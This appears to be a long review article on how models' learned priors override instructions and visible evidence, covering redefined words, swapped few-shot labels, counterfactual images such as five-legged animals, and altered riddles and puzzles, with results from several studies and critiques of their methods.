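For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open model, the margin averages 16.64 over six neutral words and falls to 8.03 with "doctor", giving an interference score of 8.61. In the neutral prompts, "forest" is about 17 million times as probable as "hospital". In the conflict prompt it is still about 3,000 times as probable, so the usual meaning of "doctor" interferes with the instruction but does not override it.

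The right answer also appears in the prompt, so the model can succeed by copying it. Asking for something that follows from the new meaning, such as "tree", would be a harder test. The control has a weakness too, because it removes "doctor" from the prompt. Some of the lost margin may come from the presence of that word, which makes related words more likely whatever the question is. Testing a prompt that mentioned a doctor but asked about "class" would show how large this effect is.

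### Four kinds of redefinition

Wang ran 176 redefinitions on 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Average interference was positive in every model and ranged from 1.31 to 2.71, which means that the familiar word cut the right answer's lead by a factor of about 4 to 15. It varied more between kinds of redefinition:

| Kind of redefinition | Example | Familiar rival | Average interference | Share of cases with interference |
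|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | small means big | tiny | 1.16 | 70% |
| Unrelated meaning | doctor means forest | hospital | 3.97 | 92% |
| Another sense or namesake | jaguar means car | animal | 2.66 | 86% |
| Technical term | thread means process | sewing | 2.54 | 84% |

In the last two kinds, the "new" meaning is often one the model already knows, which may be why these kinds cause less interference than unrelated meanings. Something similar could explain the low figure for opposites, since "small" is closely associated with "big" as well as with "tiny". But the prompts for opposites ask for "a synonym of" the word, while the others ask for "a word related to" it, so the difference in wording could be the cause instead.

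Each redefinition appeared in four framings. Interference was highest when the prompt presented the new meaning as a rule of a game (3.15), and lower for a glossary (2.06), a definition limited to one passage (1.94) and a technical document (1.75). The game prompts also had a different layout, with a separate question and a request for a short answer, so the higher score may be due to the layout rather than the game framing.

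### Stronger associations, larger models and tuning

Wang measured how strongly a model already preferred "hospital" by leaving out the definition and asking for a word related to "doctor". The strength of this preference was the log-probability of "hospital" minus that of "forest". After adjustments for word frequency, model size and several other differences, each unit of preference predicted 0.114 more interference.

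This effect is small. If one familiar rival's prior lead is 148 times another's (a difference of 5 units), the formula predicts 0.57 more interference, which reduces the right answer's lead by a further factor of 1.8. If the definition added a fixed amount of evidence to the prior, the slope should be much closer to 1. The definition therefore seems to displace most, but not all, of the familiar meaning. The slope was steepest for unrelated meanings (0.202) and indistinguishable from zero for opposites (0.026).

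Training frequency could explain the result, because a model probably learns to connect "doctor" with "hospital" by seeing them together often. But Wang measured the preference in the finished models and did not count word pairs in their training text.

In the same analysis, larger models and instruction-tuned models showed less interference. Comparing each base model with its tuned version gives a less tidy picture. The last column below combines the published averages for the three other kinds of redefinition, weighted by their number of items:

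| Model | All items, base → tuned | Opposites, base → tuned | Other kinds, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.3 → 2.6 | 1.5 → 1.7 | 3.0 → 3.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.7 → 2.6 | 1.2 → 0.6 | 2.0 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.7 → 1.7 | 2.2 → 0.4 | 3.1 → 2.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7 → 2.3 | 1.9 → 0.3 | 3.3 → 3.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 1.5 → −0.6 | 3.1 → 2.9 |

Tuning reduced overall interference in the three larger models and increased it in the two smaller ones. Most of the reduction came from opposites, which make up nearly half the items. On the other kinds of redefinition, three of the five tuned models showed more interference than their base versions. The larger Qwen and Gemma models had more interference than the smaller ones before tuning, and less after it. The regression compares models at equal strengths of prior, so its figures may not match these raw differences. Tuned models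 show less interference on average, but the average is a poor guide to any particular model or kind of redefinition.

### Restoring the margin by activation patching

Activation patching can show which parts of the prompt carry the lost margin. Wang used it on five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, with opposites in the game framing. For the rule that "small" means "big", it works as follows:

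1. Run the model on a neutral prompt, in which a word such as "thing" means "big", and save its activations, the internal values at each word and layer.
2. Run it on the conflict prompt, in which "small" means "big", and record the margin of "big" over "tiny".
3. Run the conflict prompt again, but at one layer replace the activations at chosen words with the saved ones.
4. Record the new margin.

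The chosen words are the defined word ("small"), its new meaning ("big") and the later query word ("small" again, in the question). If $M$ is the margin, the recovery score is

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{conflict}}}{M_{\text{neutral}} - M_{\text{conflict}}}.$$

With invented margins of 6 for the neutral prompt, 2 for the conflict prompt and 5 after patching, $R$ is 3/4. A score of 1 means that the patch restored the whole margin, and a negative score means that it made the conflict worse. These are the average scores for two of the models:

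| Words patched | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Defined word | 0.07 | −2.46 |
| New meaning | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Query word | 0.30 | −2.35 |
| Defined word and query word | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| All three | 1.05 | 0.99 |

The negative scores for Qwen probably arise because patching only one of the two occurrences of "small" leaves a definition of one word and a question about another. Patching all three words restored nearly all the margin in every model, with scores from 0.92 to 1.06.

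This near-complete recovery is partly to be expected, because the defined word and the query word are the only words that differ between the two prompts. Replacing their activations in an early layer is close to replacing the words themselves, and in three of the five models the best layer was one of the first few. Patching the new meaning, "big", is more informative because that word is the same in both prompts and only its surroundings differ. Adding it to the other two words raised recovery by 0.11 to 0.36. That comparison uses the layer where the three-word patch did best, which favours that patch, but the advantage remained on average when Wang chose the layer on some items and tested it on others.

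In a further test, the defined word and query word kept their matching activations, but the activations for the new meaning came from a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases. The separate scores for the two answers, before the model turns them into probabilities, show why. For Gemma-2-2B, the average changes were:

| Source of the new meaning's activations | Right answer | Familiar rival | Margin |
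|---|---|---|---|
| Same item | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
| Different item | −8.04 | −6.02 | −2.03 |

The mismatched patch suppressed the familiar answer even more than the matching patch did, but it suppressed the right answer more still, so the right answer's margin over the familiar one shrank. Suppressing the practised response is therefore not enough to restore the instructed one. Measuring only the familiar answer would have made the mismatched patch look like a success.

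It is less certain why the right answer fell. The other item usually had a different new meaning, such as "sad", so the patch may have removed "big" from the definition instead of breaking its link to "small". Wang points out that telling these explanations apart would require a second item with the same new meaning. Opposites are also the only kind of redefinition in which a stronger association did not predict more interference, so the patching can't explain why it did for the other kinds. Nobody has yet tried patching larger models on this task.

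### When the familiar meaning wins

In other tests of redefined words, the ordinary meaning does override the instruction. Redefine, a winner of the Inverse Scaling Prize, gives familiar words or symbols new meanings, such as 462 for π. McKenzie and colleagues found that larger models tended to do worse on it, as they did on sayings. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) ran Redefine's 1,244 items on much newer models. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0%. When Wu and Xiao removed the redefinitions, the two GPT models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so the redefinitions were changing their answers.

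Missing definitions are now a bigger problem for the strongest models than definitions they have seen. A contract may define "Trademarks" as the names in one exhibit and use the word pages later with no reminder. On 1,500 questions about contracts, GPT-5.6-terra got 320 wrong without the relevant definition. Supplying it fixed 163 of those errors but turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. Errors made without the definition are not overrides, since the model had no instruction to follow, only its prior. The figures are approximate because models drafted the questions and answers. Wu and Xiao reviewed 27 questions from their various sets and found faults in 14, though they had picked many of the 27 because two checking models disagreed.

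A much smaller test contains a clear override. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, gave three commercial models seven logic problems with redefined symbols. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro got six right, and Gemini 3 Pro got five. In ordinary Boolean algebra, $AB$ means "A and B", $A+B$ means "A or B", and $A'$ means "not A". One problem defined $AB$ as $A+B$ and asked for a simpler form of $AB + A'B$. Under the new definition, the expression is always true:

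$$AB + A'B = (A + B) + (A' + B) = 1.$$

GPT and Gemini answered $B$, which is right under the ordinary meaning. Claude followed the new definition, but it rejected another that described a NAND gate as behaving like an AND gate. It used the standard NAND behaviour instead, apparently treating the redefinition as a mistake.

Later text can also weaken a definition a model was following. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for 870 word pairs. In their example, the model has to read "letter" as "mouse" and complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average, the redefinition raised the probability of the substitute word ("letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. Adding one ordinary sentence after the instruction, such as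 "The mouse eats crumbs", made the usual word more probable than the substitute again.

This may not count as an override, because the instruction doesn't stop "mouse" from meaning mouse. Both endings are therefore acceptable, and the extra sentence may just prompt the model to use the normal word. The result does show that a model's first response after a definition may not predict its behaviour later in a long document.

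### Learning a new meaning from examples

A prompt can also use examples to give a word a new meaning, without stating a rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues gave models example texts in which positive texts were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". Each prompt had 16 examples per label, followed by a new text to classify. The researchers scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%.

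OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with normal labels and 22.5% with swapped ones. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing, and small models in other families hardly changed their answers. Larger models therefore followed the new meaning better, the reverse of the early results on Redefine, possibly because dozens of consistent examples are stronger evidence of what the prompt requires than a single instruction.

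Instruction tuning made models worse at following swapped labels. Scored against the original labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, which means it often followed the swap, while the accuracy of Flan-PaLM, its tuned version, never fell below chance. As a neutral control, the researchers also used meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", and the tuned models did better than the base models, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. Tuned models can therefore learn a new mapping from examples, but are less likely to use it when the labels already have meanings.

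This differs from Wang's average result, in which tuning reduced interference, probably because one kind of prompt defines the new meaning and the other conveys it through examples. Tuning gives a model practice at obeying stated requests, which should help it follow an explicit definition. It also gives practice with labels used in their normal senses, where the model can often work out the task from the label names and ignore the examples.

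Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, tested a way to weaken the familiar meanings of labels. They trained Flan-PaLM further on examples labelled with arbitrary symbols, so that it had to learn each label's meaning from the examples. None of this training used labels with swapped meanings, yet accuracy at following such swaps rose by 26.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 in the 62-billion model and 34.0 in the 540-billion model. The training clearly weakened the familiar meanings, but on average the models still did little better than guessing. The smallest model also got worse at ordinary tasks, falling from 63.9% to 57.6% when the prompt had both instructions and normal labels.

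Small open models released more recently have the same difficulty. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using up to eight examples in the prompt. When the examples' labels were swapped, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed them on 52.6% of the items in one sentiment task, which is about chance. Krishna Kumar also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but the rate could not have been anything else, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, and the two always differ. The prompts also told the models to classify each review's sentiment as positive or negative. This instruction was consistent with the familiar meanings of the labels, so a model that ignored the swap was arguably following it.

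### Does tuning replace automatic processing with control?

Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, propose a broader account of what tuning does. They argue that base models handle repeated words automatically, while tuned models do so in a controlled way. This revives the division between automatic and controlled processes that Cohen and colleagues had rejected for the Stroop task. Ren and Wang's evidence comes from *repetition priming*, the effect of having met the same word before.

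Fifteen models classified nouns such as "tiger" as living or nonliving. Each of 182 words came up four times, with between one and 15 other words in between. The priming score is the rise in the right label's log-probability margin between the first appearance and the fourth. For the Qwen2.5 models, it was:

| Parameters | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +5.18 | +3.78 |
| 3 billion | +5.59 | +3.31 |
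| 7 billion | +5.52 | +2.31 |
| 14 billion | +5.32 | −4.14 |

All seven base models gained at least 5 units, however many words came in between. Tuned models gained less, and in most of them the benefit faded as the gap grew. In two tuned models, the largest Qwen and Mistral, repetition made the right label less likely. Size alone doesn't explain that reversal, since Phi-4, a tuned model with 14 billion parameters, still gained 3.80 units.

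Ren and Wang then switched off the ten attention heads whose attention to a word's earlier appearances best predicted priming. This cut the gain from 6.89 to 2.62 in the base version of Llama 3, but hardly changed it in the tuned version (2.05 to 1.97). In forty people who did a similar task, repetition cut response times from 648 milliseconds to 539. The benefit faded with longer gaps between repetitions, as in tuned models, but repetition never made people slower.

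A smaller benefit from repetition is weak evidence of control in the Stroop sense, because the earlier answer in this task is also the right answer, so there is nothing to suppress. Much of the base models' gain also looks like copying, because only about 15% of it remained when the researchers replaced the earlier answers with dots. They accept that tuned models may simply have learned to avoid repetition. Tuned models also differed from the base models in receiving the prompts in a chat format.

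One of their additional tests does include a conflict. The models first learned to answer A for living things and B for nonliving ones, and then the labels were swapped. If base models responded automatically, as adults do when they read a word, the old label should have interfered with the new one. But the base version of Llama 3 classified both the practised words and words it hadn't seen before perfectly under the swapped labels, and its margin was larger for the practised words (5.02) than for the others (4.02).

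## Animals with an extra leg and logos with an extra stripe

A picture can conflict with training, much as the redefined words in Wang's prompts did, if it shows a familiar thing with the wrong number of parts. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five leading vision-language models pictures such as a five-legged puma and an Adidas-like logo with four stripes, and asked how many legs or stripes there were. The models gave the number shown, as instructed, only 17% of the time on average. Most of their wrong answers were the usual number, which is the practised response. These pictures contain no text to read, unlike a colour word in conflicting ink, so the competing answer has to come from what the model learned about the subject in training.

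### How the researchers altered the pictures

For the leg test, Vo and colleagues asked OpenAI's o4-mini for a list of 100 well-known animals. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash draw each animal from the side and then add one leg. After checking the results by hand, they kept 91 animals: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They used each picture at three sizes, for a total of 273 images.

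Six other sets bring the total to 1,392 images. One shows the logos of three car brands and two shoe brands on realistic cars and shoes. The researchers made the other five with code. They added or removed one star or stripe on national flags, removed or replaced one piece in the starting positions of chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess), and added or removed one row or column on game boards. They also altered classic optical illusions so that the well-known answer became wrong. The last set contains grids where the number of circles or tally marks follows a pattern in every cell except one.

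The questions avoid naming the subject. For the animals they are "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about a set of 66 unaltered images correctly. Those images are agreeing items, however, so a model can get them right from memory without counting anything. These are the average results on the altered images:

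| What the models counted | Right answers | Familiar answers | Familiar answers as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals' legs | 2.1% | 94.1% | 96% |
| Parts of logos | 6.1% | 93.0% | 99% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.3% | 88.9% | 98% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% | 92% |
| Rows and columns of boards | 2.3% | 93.5% | 96% |
| Marks in the odd cell of a grid | 22.4% | 43.5% | 56% |

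In the grids, the "familiar" answer is the number you would predict from the surrounding cells. The table leaves out the illusions, which had yes-or-no questions. The models scored 78% on the original illusions and 24% on the altered ones. The overall average of 17% includes the illusions, and without them it would be about 11%.

### What the familiar number reveals

If a model were just bad at counting, its errors should vary. It would sometimes say that a five-legged dog has three, six or seven legs. When 96% of the errors are the usual number, the model is probably relying on a prior.

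The argument is weaker for the leg test, because the usual number of legs is only one less than the correct number. A model that misses one of five legs will answer "four" even if it learned nothing about dogs in training. The grids are also a problem for the argument. The researchers invented the patterns, so no model can have memorised them, yet more than half of the errors matched the surrounding cells. This suggests that the rest of the picture can also bias a model's answer, even if the model was not trained on that subject.

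Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) designed a sharper test in *CounterCount*. They generated an ordinary picture of each subject, then edited it to change only the number of one part. Their 554 pairs cover 379 subjects, including a giraffe with five heads, a car with six wheels and a gecko with one leg. Many edits change the number by more than one, so the familiar number is often not the nearest wrong answer. For a parrot with four legs, for example, the options were two, three, four and five. A model that had miscounted would be more likely to choose three or five than the familiar two.

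The 16 models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. They gave the familiar number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%. The familiar number made up 77% of the errors, compared with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options. Results were similar when the models had to supply a number themselves.

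Pictures with a part removed provide the best evidence against the idea that models simply overlook parts. A model that overlooks parts should count too few, but models gave the familiar number, which is too high, for 64 to 67% of these pictures, compared with 22 to 36% of pictures with added parts. A sensible prior may explain some of this, because a cat that shows only three legs in a photograph usually has a fourth out of sight.

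Counting ability still affects accuracy. On altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. On ordinary pictures it did not fall in this way, presumably because a model can recall that a spider has eight legs as easily as that a bird has two.

### Naming the subject or hiding it

If recognising a picture's subject prompts a model to give the familiar number, naming the subject should lower accuracy further. Vo and colleagues added a title such as "Adidas" or "Ebbinghaus illusion" above each picture, and average accuracy fell from 17.1% to 12.6%. In a separate test on two models, they put the name in the question, and accuracy fell by 2.4 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.1 points for o4-mini. Most of o4-mini's drop came from the chess sets, where its accuracy fell from 44% to 16%.

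Alzahrani and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, replacing names with general terms, such as "parrot" with "animal", and found almost no change. The two results may be compatible. A parrot is easy to recognise without its name, and naming also had no effect in Vo's leg test, which used ordinary animals too (though accuracy there was already close to zero). Alzahrani and colleagues also turned reasoning off, while the larger loss in Vo's test was in a reasoning model, which could use the name in its reasoning.

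Hiding the subject had a clearer effect. When Vo and colleagues removed or changed the background around the parts to be counted, accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and familiar answers fell from 76% to 35%. Alzahrani and colleagues kept the counted parts sharp and blurred everything else, which raised accuracy by 4.3 points and cut familiar answers by 4.8 points. Blurring leaves more clues to the subject, since a sharp feathered leg still suggests a bird.

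These versions come closest to a neutral control, because the counting task is the same but the pull of the practised answer is weaker. Models still got most of Vo's stripped-down images wrong. They may have done so partly because they still recognised some of the subjects, but poor counting probably explains a good part of the errors.

### Does the image encoder register the extra leg?

Perhaps the models answer "four" because the image encoder does not encode the fifth leg. If so, the language model can rely only on its prior, and no instruction could help.

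The pictures are clear enough for people to count the legs. Vo and colleagues showed 78 people the animals for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. After 2 seconds, people counted the legs of altered animals correctly 94% of the time. After 0.2 seconds, they were right 50% of the time, and about two thirds of their wrong answers were the animal's usual number of legs, so people make the same mistake as the models when they barely have time to look. Tripling the width and height of the images raised the models' average accuracy on the whole benchmark by only three points.

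To look inside a model, Vo and colleagues used LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model that combines the SigLIP encoder with a language model of half a billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals using only the model's internal values at a given stage, and tested it on new pictures. They did the same for plain images of four or five rectangles, which have no familiar number. These are the percentages of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%:

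| Source of the answer | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the encoder's output | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Classifier on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, although a classifier could usually detect the difference even in the model's last layer. This is good evidence that the encoder registers something about the extra leg. It is less certain that the encoder registers the number of legs, because the five-legged pictures had gone through an extra round of editing, and a classifier trained on thousands of examples might detect traces of that. The model also distinguished four from five only 65.5% of the time in the rectangle test, where it had no practised answer to fall back on, so it has a weakness unrelated to memory.

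Vo and colleagues couldn't examine the commercial models in this way, but one of their prompts gives a hint about o4-mini. They showed it labelled pictures of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, then warned it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its familiar answers fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%, because nearly four fifths of its answers were now other wrong numbers. So o4-mini could give up the practised response but not produce the instructed one, like Qwen3-VL-8B when Zhao and colleagues warned it about the Stroop conflict. With the same prompt as o4-mini, GPT-4.1 rose from 9.5% to 60.8% accuracy. Some of that gain may come from copying, since one of the example animals had five legs, as did three quarters of the test animals.

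Models whose developers trained them to point at objects did much better. Moondream, with only two billion parameters, got 74% of the leg questions right by marking each leg and counting the marks. Molmo-72B got 90% right when it pointed first. Telling the five original models to locate each leg before counting raised their accuracy only from 2.1% to 2.8%. Models seem to need practice at counting by location, and an instruction doesn't replace it.

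### Attention to the parts that matter

A model may also detect the extra part but give it too little weight. Vo and colleagues found cases where a model attended to the right place but still answered wrongly. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five circles of an altered Audi logo, then answered "4".

Alzahrani and colleagues had marked the edited parts in every picture, so they could measure the models' attention to them. Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the marked region was 35% higher when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly, and Gemma-3-4B's was 20% higher. This doesn't show that attention caused the right answers, because a conspicuous part may both attract attention and be easy to count.

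They therefore increased the attention directly. In selected attention heads, they added $\log \alpha$ to the score of each marked piece of the image before the model turned the scores into weights. If the marked region originally had a share $w$ of a head's attention, its new share is

$$w' = \frac{\alpha w}{\alpha w + (1 - w)}.$$

With $\alpha = 3$, a region that had 10% of the attention gets 25%. Some versions also removed all of the head's attention to the rest of the image.

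Accuracy on altered pictures rose in all 14 open models, by an average of 3.3 points, and familiar answers fell by 4.0. Qwen3-VL-8B improved the most, by 5.8 points. These figures are optimistic, because the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best one. The method also requires someone to mark the relevant parts, so it can't yet help with a new picture.

Because the edit adds no information, the gain shows that some of the available evidence was underused. But the edit closes less than a tenth of the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered pictures. Either too little attention is a small part of the problem, or changing a few attention heads is a poor way to correct it.

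### Warnings, second looks and longer reasoning

A model might have noticed the extra leg but taken it for a mistake, or thought the user was asking about the species. The two wordings of Vo's question are a partial check. "Count the legs of this animal" is harder to read as a question about pumas in general than "How many". Yet accuracy across all the subjects was only about one point higher with the instruction to count.

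Explicitly telling models to look at the image also had little effect. Vo and colleagues found that average accuracy rose by 1.9 points when they told models not to rely on prior knowledge, and by 2.7 points when they asked them to double-check their answers. Alzahrani and colleagues told models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. Accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%, so few of the errors can be explained by models treating the alterations as faults in the image.

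The warning made no difference to people, who scored about 97.5% with or without it. The comparison with models slightly favours people, because each score is based on the majority answer of 25 people per picture, and all of them had passed a screening test that included six altered pictures, so they already knew what to expect.

Among the reasoning models that Vo and colleagues tested, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning to about 40%, then declined. Familiar answers kept becoming less common as the reasoning grew longer. The researchers did not control the length, so the decline in accuracy may only mean that models reason longest on the questions that are hardest for them. o3 answered 36% of the questions immediately, without reasoning.

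Alzahrani and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing four open models with reasoning off and on. Switching it on raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 points.

Tools made a larger difference, but o4-mini seldom used them. In ChatGPT it could crop and enlarge the image with code, which it did for 30% of the questions. It got 52% of those right, compared with 25% overall. It may have used the tools on the questions where they were most likely to help. Even with them, it got only 8% of the leg questions right.

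### Blue bananas and newer models

The same kind of error occurs with colours, materials and events. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CDH-Bench*, made 300 pairs of pictures, a third of them about numbers of parts. Another third show objects with the wrong properties, such as a blue banana, and the rest show unlikely relations, such as a mouse hunting a cat. These are the percentages of correct choices among four options for two of the eight models in their main comparison:

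| Kind of change | GPT-5.4, ordinary → altered | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | 90 → 48 | 80 → 79 |
| Properties of objects | 97 → 58 | 93 → 84 |
| Relations and events | 97 → 71 | 94 → 82 |

GPT-5.4 gave the commonsense answer in 73% of its errors on altered pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro made only 21 counting errors on these pictures, and in nine of them it gave the familiar number. That is close to the one-third expected if the errors were scattered, so they look more like ordinary miscounts than overrides.

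Some of the questions are unfair. In one pair, the question is what is unusual about a person's hands, even when the picture shows ordinary hands and the right answer is that both have five fingers. Another requires the density of a piece of foam, which is hard to judge by eye. Such questions may explain why Gemini scored only 80% on the ordinary counting pictures.

Scores on Vo's benchmark have risen quickly. Vo and colleagues themselves found that GPT-5 reached 31%, though only 5% on legs. Later scores come from two comparisons by the Chinese company ByteDance, ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) and ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0*:

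| Model | Score on Vo's benchmark |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5 |
| Seed2.0 Lite (April 2026) | 80.6 |

The best of these models have largely solved the benchmark, but GPT-5.4 still got more than half of it wrong. The scoring may differ from Vo's, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 16.0 in the original study. The scores also combine all the subjects, so accuracy on legs alone could be higher or lower. They predate the strongest models of late 2026.

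A high score on this benchmark may not carry over to other pictures. Vo's images have been public since 2025, and developers could have trained on them or similar ones. On the newer CounterCount pictures, with reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on ordinary pictures and 47.5% on altered ones. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 64.6% on the altered ones.

Larger models do not reliably do better than smaller ones. Vo and colleagues found that the larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL gave the familiar number more often than the smaller versions, much as larger models once did worse on familiar sayings. Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger versions did better in every newer family they tested except Gemma-3.

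### A frequency that nobody has counted

All three studies attribute the familiar answers to knowledge from training, but none counted examples in a training set. Training data presumably contains far more four-legged dogs than five-legged ones, but the ratio is unknown. It is also not known whether the prior comes mainly from pictures or from text, though people seldom bother to write that a dog has four legs.

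Vo and colleagues listed their subjects from what they judged the most popular to the least. Accuracy rises from animals to logos, flags and chess pieces, but falls back to 2% for game boards. The boards are a poor test of whether popularity lowers accuracy, since some require counting 19 lines. In CounterCount, models gave the familiar number for 73% of altered insects and other crawling creatures, but only 9% of altered buildings. Insects almost always have six legs, while houses vary in their number of chimneys, so consistency could matter as much as frequency. Insect legs are also thinner and more numerous, which makes them harder to count.

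An experiment similar to MacLeod and Dunbar's work with unfamiliar shapes could separate these possibilities. Researchers could invent a four-legged animal, train copies of one model on different numbers of pictures of it, and then show each copy a five-legged version. If frequency is the cause, copies trained on more pictures should answer "four" more often, even if all of them can count five legs on an unfamiliar animal.

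## Altered puzzles that models answer as if they were the originals

The Fibonacci rabbit puzzle begins with one pair of newborn rabbits. Each pair matures in a month and then produces another pair every month, so the number of pairs goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changed the puzzle by making the first pair "permanently infertile", so there is only ever one pair. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as only "temporarily infertile", and went on to the Fibonacci numbers. A model answering without long reasoning got the altered puzzle right.

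A model that counts four legs on a five-legged puma may never have detected the extra leg. Here the model wrote about the changed condition before replacing it, so it can't have missed the change.

### Riddles with the trick removed

More recent models still make this kind of mistake, at least when they answer without extended reasoning. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a plain answer would do. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible if his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, the day after he arrived, so the riddle no longer needs a trick answer.

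Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered every riddle ten times. They got 84.9% of the originals right and 50.7% of the altered versions. All nine did worse on the altered ones, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell the least. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick. That figure includes tricks that don't belong to the original riddle, so some of these errors come from a habit of looking for tricks in riddles rather than from a memorised answer. Some of the altered questions, such as "What do you call a fly with wings?", are also strange enough to suggest a trick.

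A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, answering 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions correctly. But the researchers left out answers from people who already knew the riddle, so the remaining answers rarely came from someone who had a memorised solution to resist.

Fascendini and colleagues measured memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Each additional unit on the memorisation score was associated with 43% higher odds of solving the original riddle and 24% lower odds of solving the altered version. Models memorise repeated text more readily, so this is indirect evidence that training frequency matters. However, the result is a correlation across riddles, and famous riddles may happen to have odder altered versions.

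*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes a similar error with the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. Several models still recommended switching in a variant where the contestant does better by staying. Familiar wording can also help models. When the researchers disguised classic paradoxes but kept the probabilities the same, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average.

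### The same easy question in a new setting

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made trivial versions of 97 well-known puzzles. A model might fail an altered puzzle in any wording, so as a neutral control they moved 64 of these into new settings with the same logic.

One of the original puzzles is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero, but the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and none of these can reach zero in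 steps of 3.

The trivial version has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon. Now the purple and yellow ones can simply pair off and all turn maroon. In the new setting, the chameleons become supporters of three football clubs, with equal numbers at two of them. These are the percentages of right answers on the 64 puzzles for six of the nine models:

| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in new setting |
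|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All nine models did better in the new setting, with average accuracy rising from 52% to 62%, so the familiar wording does interfere. But on average they still failed more than a third of these supposedly obvious questions when the text no longer resembled a famous puzzle. A misleading cue can cause errors even when there is no famous original. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), six of seven models preferred walking to a car wash 100 metres away, although the car has to be there to be washed.

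The wrong answers suggest a larger role for memorization. On the full set of 97, o1 got 39 trivial puzzles wrong, and in 22 of those cases it gave nearly the same solution as for the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 20 of its 36 wrong answers. Perhaps the new settings still triggered memorized solutions, so the 10-point difference would underestimate the effect of memorization. Or a model that can't solve the easy puzzle may fall back on a memorized solution, in which case it would have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

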